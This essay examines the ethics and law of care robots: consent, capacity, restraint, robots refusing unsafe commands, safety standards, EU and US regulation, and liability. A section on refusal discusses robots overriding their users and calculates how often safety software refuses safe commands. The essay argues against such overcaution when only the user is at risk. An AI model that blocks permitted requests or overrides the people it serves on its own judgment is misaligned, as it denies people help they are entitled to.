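Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) argue in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* that disabled people face "ableist paternalism", which is interference based on the mistaken assumption that people need helping or saving just because they are disabled. This can mean giving them unwanted help, or dismissing their decisions on the grounds that they don't really know what they want.

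Their example is María, who lives alone after a stroke and refuses visits from a nurse. Her son Matthew offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she doesn't want it. In their view, the robot would act paternalistically every time it alerted Matthew without her consent. They call this "robot-mediated" paternalism because the robot's designers gave it this behaviour. They want mother and son to decide together, but leave open what should happen if the two can't agree.

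The critique applies well to the man who wants to walk. If his carers would let a non-disabled man take a similar risk, his disability alone can't justify stopping him.

Many people involved in care seem to think the person's own decision should stand, at least when little is at stake. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) describes a scenario in which a resident refuses a therapy session after a robot's reminder. Every group of participants put the resident's autonomy above care, though all except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person first. One relative said that "ultimately the human decides". This support has limits, since one participant put safety first in another scenario.

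Giving the user the final say works poorly in the third case, because if the man's right over his own body is a reason to obey him, the visitor's right over her body is also a reason to stop the arm.

### The case for a few exceptions

Danger to other people is the easiest exception to defend. Another is the loss of the person's capacity to make the decision. Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care can sometimes mean overriding a decision, and they mention carers who have to step in for safety when looking after people with dementia.

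Commands given in error are different, because obeying them may not get the person what they want. Two diners told the Washington feeding arm to bring them an empty fork. It would have helped them if the robot had asked, "The fork is empty. Shall I go back for more?" If a mistake would affect only the user, a question is usually enough, and the robot can obey if they repeat the command.

These exceptions could grow to cover every decision that carers disagree with. Carers who think no sensible person would walk after two falls could treat the man's wish to walk as a mistake, or as a sign that he no longer understands the danger.

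### What makes a yes valid

According to Sarathy and colleagues, consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, decides voluntarily, and has the information they need.

For the man of 82, the information should include what the risk adds up to. Suppose that he has a 2% chance of falling on each walk, and that one fall in ten injures him seriously. Over 30 walks, his chance of at least one fall is:

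1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

His chance of at least one serious injury is:

1 − 0.998³⁰ ≈ 6%

He may think "2%" sounds small and "45%" sounds alarming, so he should hear both figures, along with what he would lose by staying indoors. His agreement also has to be voluntary. If staff will take him to the garden only when he wears a harness, he is agreeing to it partly under pressure.

Sarathy and colleagues also distinguish several forms of consent, some of which don't involve a yes at all.

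| Form | What it means | How it might arise with a care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Express | The person puts their agreement into words | "Yes, wash my arm" |
| Inferred | The person is willing and shows it by what they do | She holds her arm out to the cloth |
| Apparent | The person isn't willing, but it is reasonable to think they are | She holds her arm out to reach her glass |
| Presumed | The person hasn't agreed, but would if there were time to ask | The robot steadies her as she falls |
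| Constructive | A reasonable person would agree, so the law allows a minor act despite an objection | The robot holds her wheelchair back while paramedics run past |

Presumed consent can't justify washing the woman with dementia, because she has just refused. Constructive consent can't either, since it covers only minor acts, and Sarathy and colleagues call it controversial even for those.

Consent also covers only certain actions, so a person who agrees to be fed hasn't agreed to have their face wiped. In one example, a restaurant host steps towards a guest and says "May I?", and the guest extends his arms. The guest has agreed to have his coat taken, but not to be patted down.

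### How a person takes it back

A person can withdraw consent at any time, and can attach conditions to it. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish between signals that call for different responses from a robot. "No" or "stop" means the robot should stop and move away, unless it is holding the person up. "Not yet" means it may ask again later. "Only if Anna stays" means it should stop when Anna leaves the room.

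A robot that asked again every 30 seconds after "not yet" could wear someone down until they gave in. HRI Value Compass summarises research in which participants rejected physical restraint by robots but accepted repeated reminders, for example about medication. Repeated reminders seem reasonable for a person who can leave the room, but someone in bed can't get away from them, so the robot should wait longer each time before asking again and eventually leave the matter to a carer.

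People with dementia may withdraw consent by stiffening, crying or pulling away. In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (2022), Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues asked 16 nurses about a planned robot that would turn bedridden patients and hold them in position. The nurses thought it could frighten patients, especially those with cognitive illnesses, and one worried that it might break a patient's bones if their muscles resisted. Resistance is therefore a reason to stop the robot, both because the patient could be injured and because they may be withdrawing consent.

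Some people let a robot continue although they clearly dislike what it is doing. Sarathy and colleagues call this reluctant consent. It may be enough in law, but they argue that it is a reason to look for an alternative. If a woman shuts her eyes and turns her face away whenever the robot washes her, her carers should ask whether she would prefer a person to do it.

### Capacity for one decision at a time

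Sarathy and colleagues describe the law as treating "the mentally disordered" as unable to consent. The law for carers in England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, is more precise. Under the Act, capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time, and everyone aged 16 or over is presumed to have it. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable, even with help, to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up or communicate a choice. An unwise decision doesn't prove that they lack capacity.

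The man understands that he might fall and has weighed that risk against his mornings in the garden, so his carers can try to persuade him to stay indoors but can't use the Act to keep him there.

The woman's case is harder because she may be able to choose between a bath and a flannel but not to understand that her skin will break down if nobody cleans it. If so, her carers must act in her best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would achieve the same purpose. They could come back after lunch, send the carer she likes, let her hold the cloth, or clean only the soiled skin.

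If none of this works, the Act allows restraint on two further conditions. The person using it must reasonably believe that it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. One missed wash would hardly justify restraint, but urine on an open sore might. If she has given someone a power of attorney that covers the decision, carers can't normally overrule the attorney's decision.

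The conditions depend on what somebody reasonably believes at the time, so a carer should make this judgement for each wash. A designer who programmed the robot months earlier couldn't have known about the sore.

These conditions cover only harm to the person who lacks capacity. The ordinary law on assault and negligence protects visitors.

### What a person without capacity can still refuse

In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave more weight to the wishes of people who lack capacity. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, explain that such people can give or withhold valid consent to confinement. They need only a basic awareness of their living arrangements and a way to show whether they are happy with them. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about the person's attitude. Calm behaviour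 counts for less if the person is taking sedatives that could suppress an objection.

*A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (Sales and Simler, 2026) is a court judgment on when care arrangements amount to a "deprivation of liberty", which requires formal authorisation. The court overruled its own 2014 decision, under which a person could be deprived of liberty however content they were. The judgment puts the number of people affected by the old approach at over 400,000.

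The ruling is about confinement, so a woman's happiness in her care home doesn't count as agreement to be washed. But its reasoning supports taking her refusal of a wash seriously, since a person who can't weigh up medical information may still know whether she is happy or unhappy about something basic.

The ruling gives less protection to people who can't express any view through words or behaviour. The court held that they can't legally count as deprived of liberty, because nobody is overriding their will. Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, three charities that took part in the case, said the decision "sets us back decades", according to a document published by the UK Parliament. Sales and Simler reply that other safeguards remain, including the right to respect for private life and the duty to act in a person's best interests. Care providers should still seek authorisation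 if a person's wishes are unclear or keep changing, Social Work Today reports.

In American nursing homes, by contrast, federal regulations give residents the right to be free from physical restraints that staff use for discipline or convenience and that the resident's medical symptoms don't require. A home that uses a restraint must choose the least restrictive option for the shortest time and keep reviewing whether it's needed. Under federal guidance, a tendency to fall doesn't by itself justify restraint, so a nursing home couldn't strap the 82-year-old man into his chair merely because he might fall.

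Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further than either. It recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and it requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. The UN committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that states should stop letting others decide in a person's "best interests". If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee wants decisions to follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences.

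Many governments don't accept this reading, and the Mental Capacity Act still uses best interests. The committee's approach can also support opposite decisions. If the woman always took great pride in her appearance, her long-held preferences favour the wash, but her present will is against it. The convention doesn't specify which should count for more, though it does require her carers to ask what she would want.

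### When does a robot become a restraint?

Under the Mental Capacity Act, someone restrains a person by using or threatening force to make them do something they resist. Restricting their freedom of movement is also restraint, whether or not they resist. Acts that most people would consider helpful can count as restraint, and the official notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give the examples of pulling someone away from a road and putting a seat belt on them in a car.

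A locked front door restrains a resident who doesn't have the code, according to Care England's *How does the Mental Capacity Act define restraint?*. By the same reasoning, a robot that parks across a doorway restrains a resident who can't get past it, even if it never touches her and she doesn't complain. Her contentment may mean that she isn't deprived of her liberty under the Supreme Court's test, but her carers would still have to justify the restraint.

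American guidance applies a more physical test, under which a device is a restraint if it is attached to or next to the resident's body, the resident can't easily remove it, and it restricts their movement or their access to their own body. The inflatable skirt that catches people when they fall could come close to meeting this test, because some wearers can't take it off without help. A walking frame that locks during a fall is easier to defend if the user agreed to it beforehand and can press a button to release it, because without the button it could hold them in place for hours.

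Carers can also restrict someone's movement by taking a machine away. If they switch off a powered wheelchair, its user cannot leave the room. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024) makes a related point about Paro, a robotic seal that some care-home residents become very attached to. Staff may remove it to encourage residents to socialise, but an autistic resident could lose a source of relief as well as a choice.

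HRI Value Compass rules out a robot ever restraining someone on purpose. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) quotes a warning from Sharkey and Sharkey that restraining people to avoid harm could lead to "authoritarian robotics". By contrast, *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) argues that it might sometimes be desirable for a robot to exert authority over a person with a health condition, and recommends deciding case by case.

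A washing robot should withdraw when the woman it is washing resists, even if it could conceivably hold her more gently than a tired carer would. Restraint distresses carers as well as the woman, so carers who have to do it themselves have a strong reason to try everything else first. If a robot would restrain her for them, they might stop trying alternatives such as using a flannel, asking her favourite carer to help or coming back after lunch. If the law allows restraint, a person should carry it out, watch her face and be answerable for it.

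### Refusing to act and acting by force

Guide dogs learn to disobey unsafe commands, which trainers call intelligent disobedience. If a blind handler says "forward" at a kerb as a car approaches, the dog stays where it is. It refuses only that unsafe step, and the handler still directs the journey.

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, a co-author of the paper on consent, gave a small humanoid robot a similar ability in 2015. When a person told it to walk forward at the edge of a table, it answered that this was unsafe and stayed put. When the person promised to catch it, it walked. The robot gave a reason, and the person could supply a fact it lacked.

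Refusing is usually less serious than using force. If a robot won't fetch a bottle of whisky, its user can still ask somebody else, but he loses that choice if the robot takes the glass out of his hand. This difference shrinks as people become more dependent on the robot. If a man can't stand up without it, its refusal to help keeps him in his chair about as effectively as a restraining belt would. Wilson (2022), in *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, notes that too little help can limit a person's independence, just as too much can make them feel controlled.

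Refusing a command can also amount to force. A robot that is holding someone and won't let go is restraining them. A woman who says "let go" while a robot is holding her wrist needs it to obey at once.

The robot may also be wrong. Suppose that one command in 1,000 would hurt somebody, and that the software catches 95% of these but also refuses 2% of safe commands. In 1,000 commands, it would make about 20 mistaken refusals:

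0.02 × 999 ≈ 20

Only about one of the robot's refusals would be correct, and nearly all would be mistakes, as with fall alarms. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically that a robot can serve an error-prone person better by working out what they want than by following every order. But it can lose this advantage if its model of the person leaves out something they care about. A walking robot whose software scores only falls and injuries would have no way to account for how much the garden matters to the person.

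When only the user is in danger, the robot should warn them and then do as they say. It could tell an 82-year-old man that the path is wet, suggest a dry one, and take him down the wet one if he still wants to go. He shouldn't have to argue with it every morning, so the robot should warn him only when something has changed.

The robot arm should stop if a visitor is in its path, whether its user made a mistake or lost his temper, and it doesn't need to detect which. Pressing the same button again shouldn't override the stop, because the user can't accept the risk on her behalf. He should be able to send the arm by another route or ask her to move. If the software has mistaken a coat on a chair for a person, someone else in the room could confirm that the path is clear. If the user is alone, he could steer the arm himself at a speed and force too low to injure anyone, so that the error doesn't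 keep him from reaching his lunch.

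## What do safety standards and laws require?

The main robot safety standards and product laws in the European Union and the United States call for deliberate starts, working stops and limits on force. None has a general rule that a care robot must ask for approval before each movement, and they mostly leave the manufacturer to decide which movements need it. They also rarely specify who must be able to reach the stop.

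Manufacturers must obey laws, but they can choose whether to follow the technical standards written by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised, authorities there presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

### The standard for personal care robots

The first safety standard for service robots was ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), usually known by its number, ISO 13482. It was still the current edition in June 2026. It concentrates on three types of robot:

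- mobile servant robots, which travel around and hand over objects or information
- physical assistant robots, which support or strengthen a person's movements
- person carrier robots, which transport people

The standard has clauses on starting, restarting, stopping, operating modes and manual controls. Another clause covers hazards from "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". But it allows an autonomous mode, in which people rarely intervene, so it can't require confirmation before every movement.

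Guidance from ISO (2019) lets the manufacturer decide whether a robot needs confirmation before it moves. The manufacturer should judge carefully which actions the robot can take by itself without an unacceptable risk of harm. If a feeding arm's camera system often gets the position of the mouth wrong, the manufacturer might conclude that the arm should wait for the user's confirmation. Another manufacturer could decide that limiting the arm's force is enough.

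Because personal care robots work so close to people, the guidance also allows a robot to reach a safe state without a protective stop. It can slow down as someone approaches or steer around them.

When a robot is meant to touch its user, the manufacturer should make sure the contact causes no pain or discomfort and plan how the robot will start and end it. This isn't a rule about consent, because a user may not want even a gentle touch.

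The force limits had a weak basis because, when ISO published the standard, there was no complete, internationally recognised data on how hard an impact has to be to cause pain or injury. The standard's introduction suggested that later editions might include better figures for groups such as children and older people.

### A revision in its final stages

In June 2026, ISO listed the replacement edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft, still awaiting approval. The testing company Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026", which suggests that the new edition has been published or soon will be. A manufacturer should check which edition is current before designing a robot to either.

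*Robotics*, from the British standards body BSI, gives the reasons for the revision. When ISO wrote the first edition, few service robots were in use, and the committee paid too little attention to the hazards of each type. Some requirements also didn't reflect which robot parts manufacturers could buy.

The voting draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in general. It adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts, and covers wearable robots in more detail. It also has headings for restart interlocks, robots with several command devices, protection against unauthorised use and moving a robot in an emergency. These headings address problems that arise when a nurse, a resident and a remote operator share a robot.

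The draft removes person carriers and sets no requirements for transporting people, so a non-medical robot that carries someone across a room would lose some of its current coverage. The final text could still differ.

In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, criticises the revision. Lee argues that safety depends on how the robot and the person affect each other, and that the standard has no binding criteria or tests for hazards that arise from this interaction. A woman might flinch, for example, when a robot moves a fork towards her. The camera loses her face, the arm changes course, and she flinches again. Every movement could stay within the speed and force limits while the meal becomes steadily more frightening.

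That seems right about this kind of hazard, but the draft does include tests. It has a section on verifying autonomous decisions and an annex of performance requirements for safety functions. Lee also objects that the standard has no enforcement mechanism, but this is true of every ISO standard, because enforcement comes from laws and contracts.

Lee's question about whose body counts as normal ("Whose gait sets the baseline?") is harder to answer. He notes that the working groups don't systematically include older people. The MRBA walking robot's repeated false alarms for a woman with a spinal cord injury show why the baseline matters. According to a footnote in the draft, designers should consider whether the figures in some related standards, such as those for how fast people move, suit older people and children, but the draft doesn't provide figures that do.

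### When does a care robot become a medical device?

ISO 13482 excludes medical devices, and so does the draft revision. The boundary depends on what the manufacturer intends the robot to do, so identical machines can fall on different sides of it. ISO's guidance gives these examples:

| Robot | Intended use | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Exoskeleton | Makes up for a patient's disabled limbs | Medical |
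| The same exoskeleton | Helps a medical worker move a patient | Personal care |
| Transfer robot | Moves a patient between bed and wheelchair | Medical |
| Mobile robot | Serves food and drinks | Personal care |
| The same mobile robot | Also manages and dispenses a patient's medication | Both |

By this test, a feeding arm for someone who can't lift a spoon is a medical robot, because it compensates for a disability. Most machines that feed, lift or steady disabled people would also be medical robots, so the standard for personal care robots wouldn't cover them.

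The manufacturer chooses the intended use of a robot that could belong to more than one category. It can't escape medical rules by avoiding the word "medical", because EU law also considers advertising and instructions. But a company could sell a general-purpose arm for fetching drinks and let families find out for themselves that it can also feed someone.

The guidance partly covers this. If someone alters a non-medical robot's software to give it a medical task, whoever is responsible for the change should carry out a new risk assessment. Few families could do that, though a university laboratory probably could.

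Medical robots usually follow IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment. If the equipment needs an emergency stop, the operator must be able to reach it easily, and using it must not create a new hazard. The operator is whoever handles the equipment, which can be the patient. A patient who operates her own feeding arm should therefore have the stop within reach. But if a nurse operates a lifting machine, a stop within the nurse's reach could satisfy the rule, even if the patient can't reach it.

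IEC 80601-2-78, published in 2019, adds requirements for medical robots that rehabilitate or assess patients' movement, or compensate for its loss. It covers hazards that most hospital equipment doesn't pose, such as a powered part that moves someone's limb. The standard probably applies to many feeding arms and walking robots, but a manufacturer would have to check whether its product meets the definition.

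### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Most rules about stopping are written for machines that stay where they are when they lose power. A robot on a wide wheeled base usually does, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If someone cuts the power while it is leaning over a bed, it may fall on the person it was helping.

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively balance themselves. It will not apply to humanoids in people's homes. The standard was still in development in March 2026, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), an article by Novanta, a robot parts supplier.

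A home standard would need to define a safe stop for a legged robot that can't simply switch off. The robot might put down what it is holding, step back and kneel before cutting its own power. That takes time, so it may need one control that stops the arms immediately and a slower procedure for the legs. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) has separate chapters on stability and human-robot interaction.

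ISO is also writing a standard for safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, which was still a working draft in April 2026. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Far fewer of the studies covered standards than physical safety.

### European machinery law

Machines placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the 2006 Machinery Directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the directive on that date. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document.

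The two laws have much the same rules on starting and stopping. A machine may start, or restart after a stop, only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. This is the closest machinery law comes to requiring confirmation before movement, but it covers starting the machine and not each movement, so one press could start a feeding robot on a whole meal. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard.

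Stop controls take priority over start controls. Machines generally need an emergency stop that people can recognise and reach quickly, unless it wouldn't reduce the risk. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine. The Washington feeding arm likewise did not restart automatically after a sensor fault.

If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls. A care home would follow the same approach if it let one person steer a robot and anyone stop it.

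These laws distinguish between an operator, who runs or maintains the machine, and an exposed person, who is in its danger zone. A person being washed by a robot may count only as an exposed person. The law protects her from injury, but many of its requirements for controls are meant for operators, so a carer across the room may have better access to the controls than she does.

Machines that lift people are an exception. The people being lifted must generally be able to control the upward and downward movement. Their controls must "override any other devices controlling the same movement", apart from emergency stops. The controls must also be hold-to-run, meaning that the machine moves only while the control is held, unless the part carrying the people is fully enclosed.

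This rule gives the person more power than anything else in machinery law. It would apply to a lifting robot if its sling or arms count as a "carrier", the part that supports people while the machine lifts them. The manufacturer of a machine that follows a fixed path, as AIREC did, would need a strong reason to give the person no control. The rule allows other arrangements where safety requires them, which could cover patients who can't operate a control, but a manufacturer shouldn't assume that every patient is in that group.

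The new regulation adds duties for machines with some autonomy. Where relevant, a machine designed with self-evolving behaviour must "communicate its planned actions" to operators in a way they can understand, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. In the experiment with Cody, spoken warnings made students more tense, which suggests that manufacturers should test how their machines deliver such announcements.

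The regulation also limits remote supervision of mobile machines while they work autonomously. A supervisor may start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, but only if they can see the area where it is working, directly or through a camera. Direct teleoperation is a different situation, but if an operator must see the room to restart a robot, it seems reasonable to require a clear view of a person's face when an operator uses a robot to dress them.

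### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which is relevant to someone who has approved a robot's movements thousands of times. But it doesn't require approval before each action. It requires such confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

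Article 14 also doesn't require the overseer to be the person the system affects. An organisation that uses a high-risk system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A care home could choose a nurse, and Article 14 wouldn't give the resident her own way to stop the robot.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline simplification omnibus packages*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, includes medical devices in the second group.

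Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, machinery is no longer in the AI Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These should apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14.

The purpose is to spare manufacturers from satisfying two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French occupational safety body, notes that the effect will depend on how the Commission words the new requirements. For about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, a home robot could be subject to its general safety rules but not yet to the equivalent of Article 14.

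The Commission could use this time to settle who should oversee a machine that touches someone, since copying Article 14 unchanged would leave that open. A rule written for machinery could require either a stop that the person being touched can operate or an explanation of why that isn't possible.

### The American rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household products.

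The FDA puts devices into three classes according to risk. Its category of "daily activity assist devices" includes eating aids intended for medical purposes. These are in class I, the lowest-risk class, and generally don't need FDA clearance before they are sold. Manufacturers still have to register and report deaths and serious injuries. Powered exoskeletons are in class II, which has additional requirements.

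The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve home robots before they go on sale. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must promptly report it to the agency, which can seek a recall. The system is therefore better at removing a robot after it has hurt people than at ensuring beforehand that its users can stop it.

Voluntary standards cover some of what laws leave out. Intertek names UL 3300 as the North American standard for service robots. Retailers and insurers may require certification even where no law does.

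### A feeding arm and a home robot

Suppose one company sells a feeding arm as a medical device for people who can't use their arms, and another sells a wheeled home robot that fetches drinks and tidies up.

| | Feeding arm | Home robot |
|---|---|---|
| EU product law | Medical Device Regulation, plus any machinery requirements that are more specific | Machinery Directive, replaced by the Machinery Regulation on 20 January 2027 |
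| Main safety standards | IEC 60601-1 and probably IEC 80601-2-78 | ISO 13482 |
| Human oversight under EU AI rules | Article 14 from 2 August 2028, if its AI counts as high-risk | Equivalent machinery requirements by 2 August 2028, if its AI counts as high-risk |
| US regulator | FDA | CPSC |
| Must it ask before each movement? | No general rule | No general rule |
| Must the person it touches be able to reach the stop? | Not expressly, but the design must take users' disabilities into account | Not expressly |

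The feeding arm would probably also be in the lowest EU risk class, so its manufacturer could certify it without an outside assessor. AI in a regulated product is generally high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, so Article 14 might not apply to the arm even after August 2028. The manufacturer of a machine that puts a fork in someone's mouth could therefore have weaker duties on human oversight than the maker of software that sorts job applications.

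Medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use by considering the physical condition of the intended users, which the regulation describes as "design for lay, professional, disabled or other users". If a company sells a feeding arm to people who can't move their hands, a hand-operated button is hard to defend as their only way to stop it. The company could provide a socket for a head switch, or show that another control works just as well. If it assumes that a carer will always be nearby, it should say so and consider what happens when the carer leaves the room.

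The company has to consider foreseeable misuse of the home robot as well as its intended use. Someone who owns a robot with two arms may well ask it to help his mother put on a cardigan. The company could make the robot refuse, or design and test it for that job. If the company advertises the robot as a dressing aid for disabled people, it may count as a medical device.

A home care robot needs an emergency stop that people can reach quickly. An assessor might accept a button on the robot's head when thinking of a standing owner, but reject it when thinking of someone lying in bed. The law is general enough to support either reading, so the risk assessment should state who will be near the robot and what they can reach.

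### Who is liable when a stop fails?

ISO's guidance assumes that the manufacturer is fully responsible for what a robot does autonomously, and that a user who follows the instructions isn't. The guidance isn't law, so courts don't have to follow it, but product liability law often leads to a similar result.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defective products cause, even if the injured person can't show that anyone was careless. The directive treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by its own update. Courts in most American states apply a similar form of strict liability to defective products, though the details vary.

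A feeding arm's software could steer the fork towards a man's eye, and the fork could injure him if the stop button doesn't register his press. He would normally have to prove that the arm was defective and that the defect caused his injury. Under the new directive, a court can presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use, or if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The stop button's failure would probably count as an obvious malfunction.

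If the stop button worked but a carer had put it out of the user's reach, the user might have a negligence claim against the carer's employer. The manufacturer could also be partly liable if the instructions never explained where to put the button. If a remote operator heard the user say "stop" and carried on, the operator's employer would be an obvious party to sue. A relative who changed the software to remove a force limit might be liable for that change.

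Cases in which the stop worked as designed are harder. Suppose a resident stops a robot while it is washing her, but a nurse clears the stop and the robot gently finishes. The resident may have no product claim, because the robot did what its manufacturer intended and caused no physical damage. Her complaint would be against the people who overruled her, under the law on consent, capacity and restraint.

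A resident and a nurse may disagree about who pressed what, and many of these disputes could be settled from records. The robot should log each command, stop and restart, along with who gave it. The log should also include presses that had no effect, if the hardware can detect them. Otherwise, a failed stop may look as if nobody tried to stop the robot.
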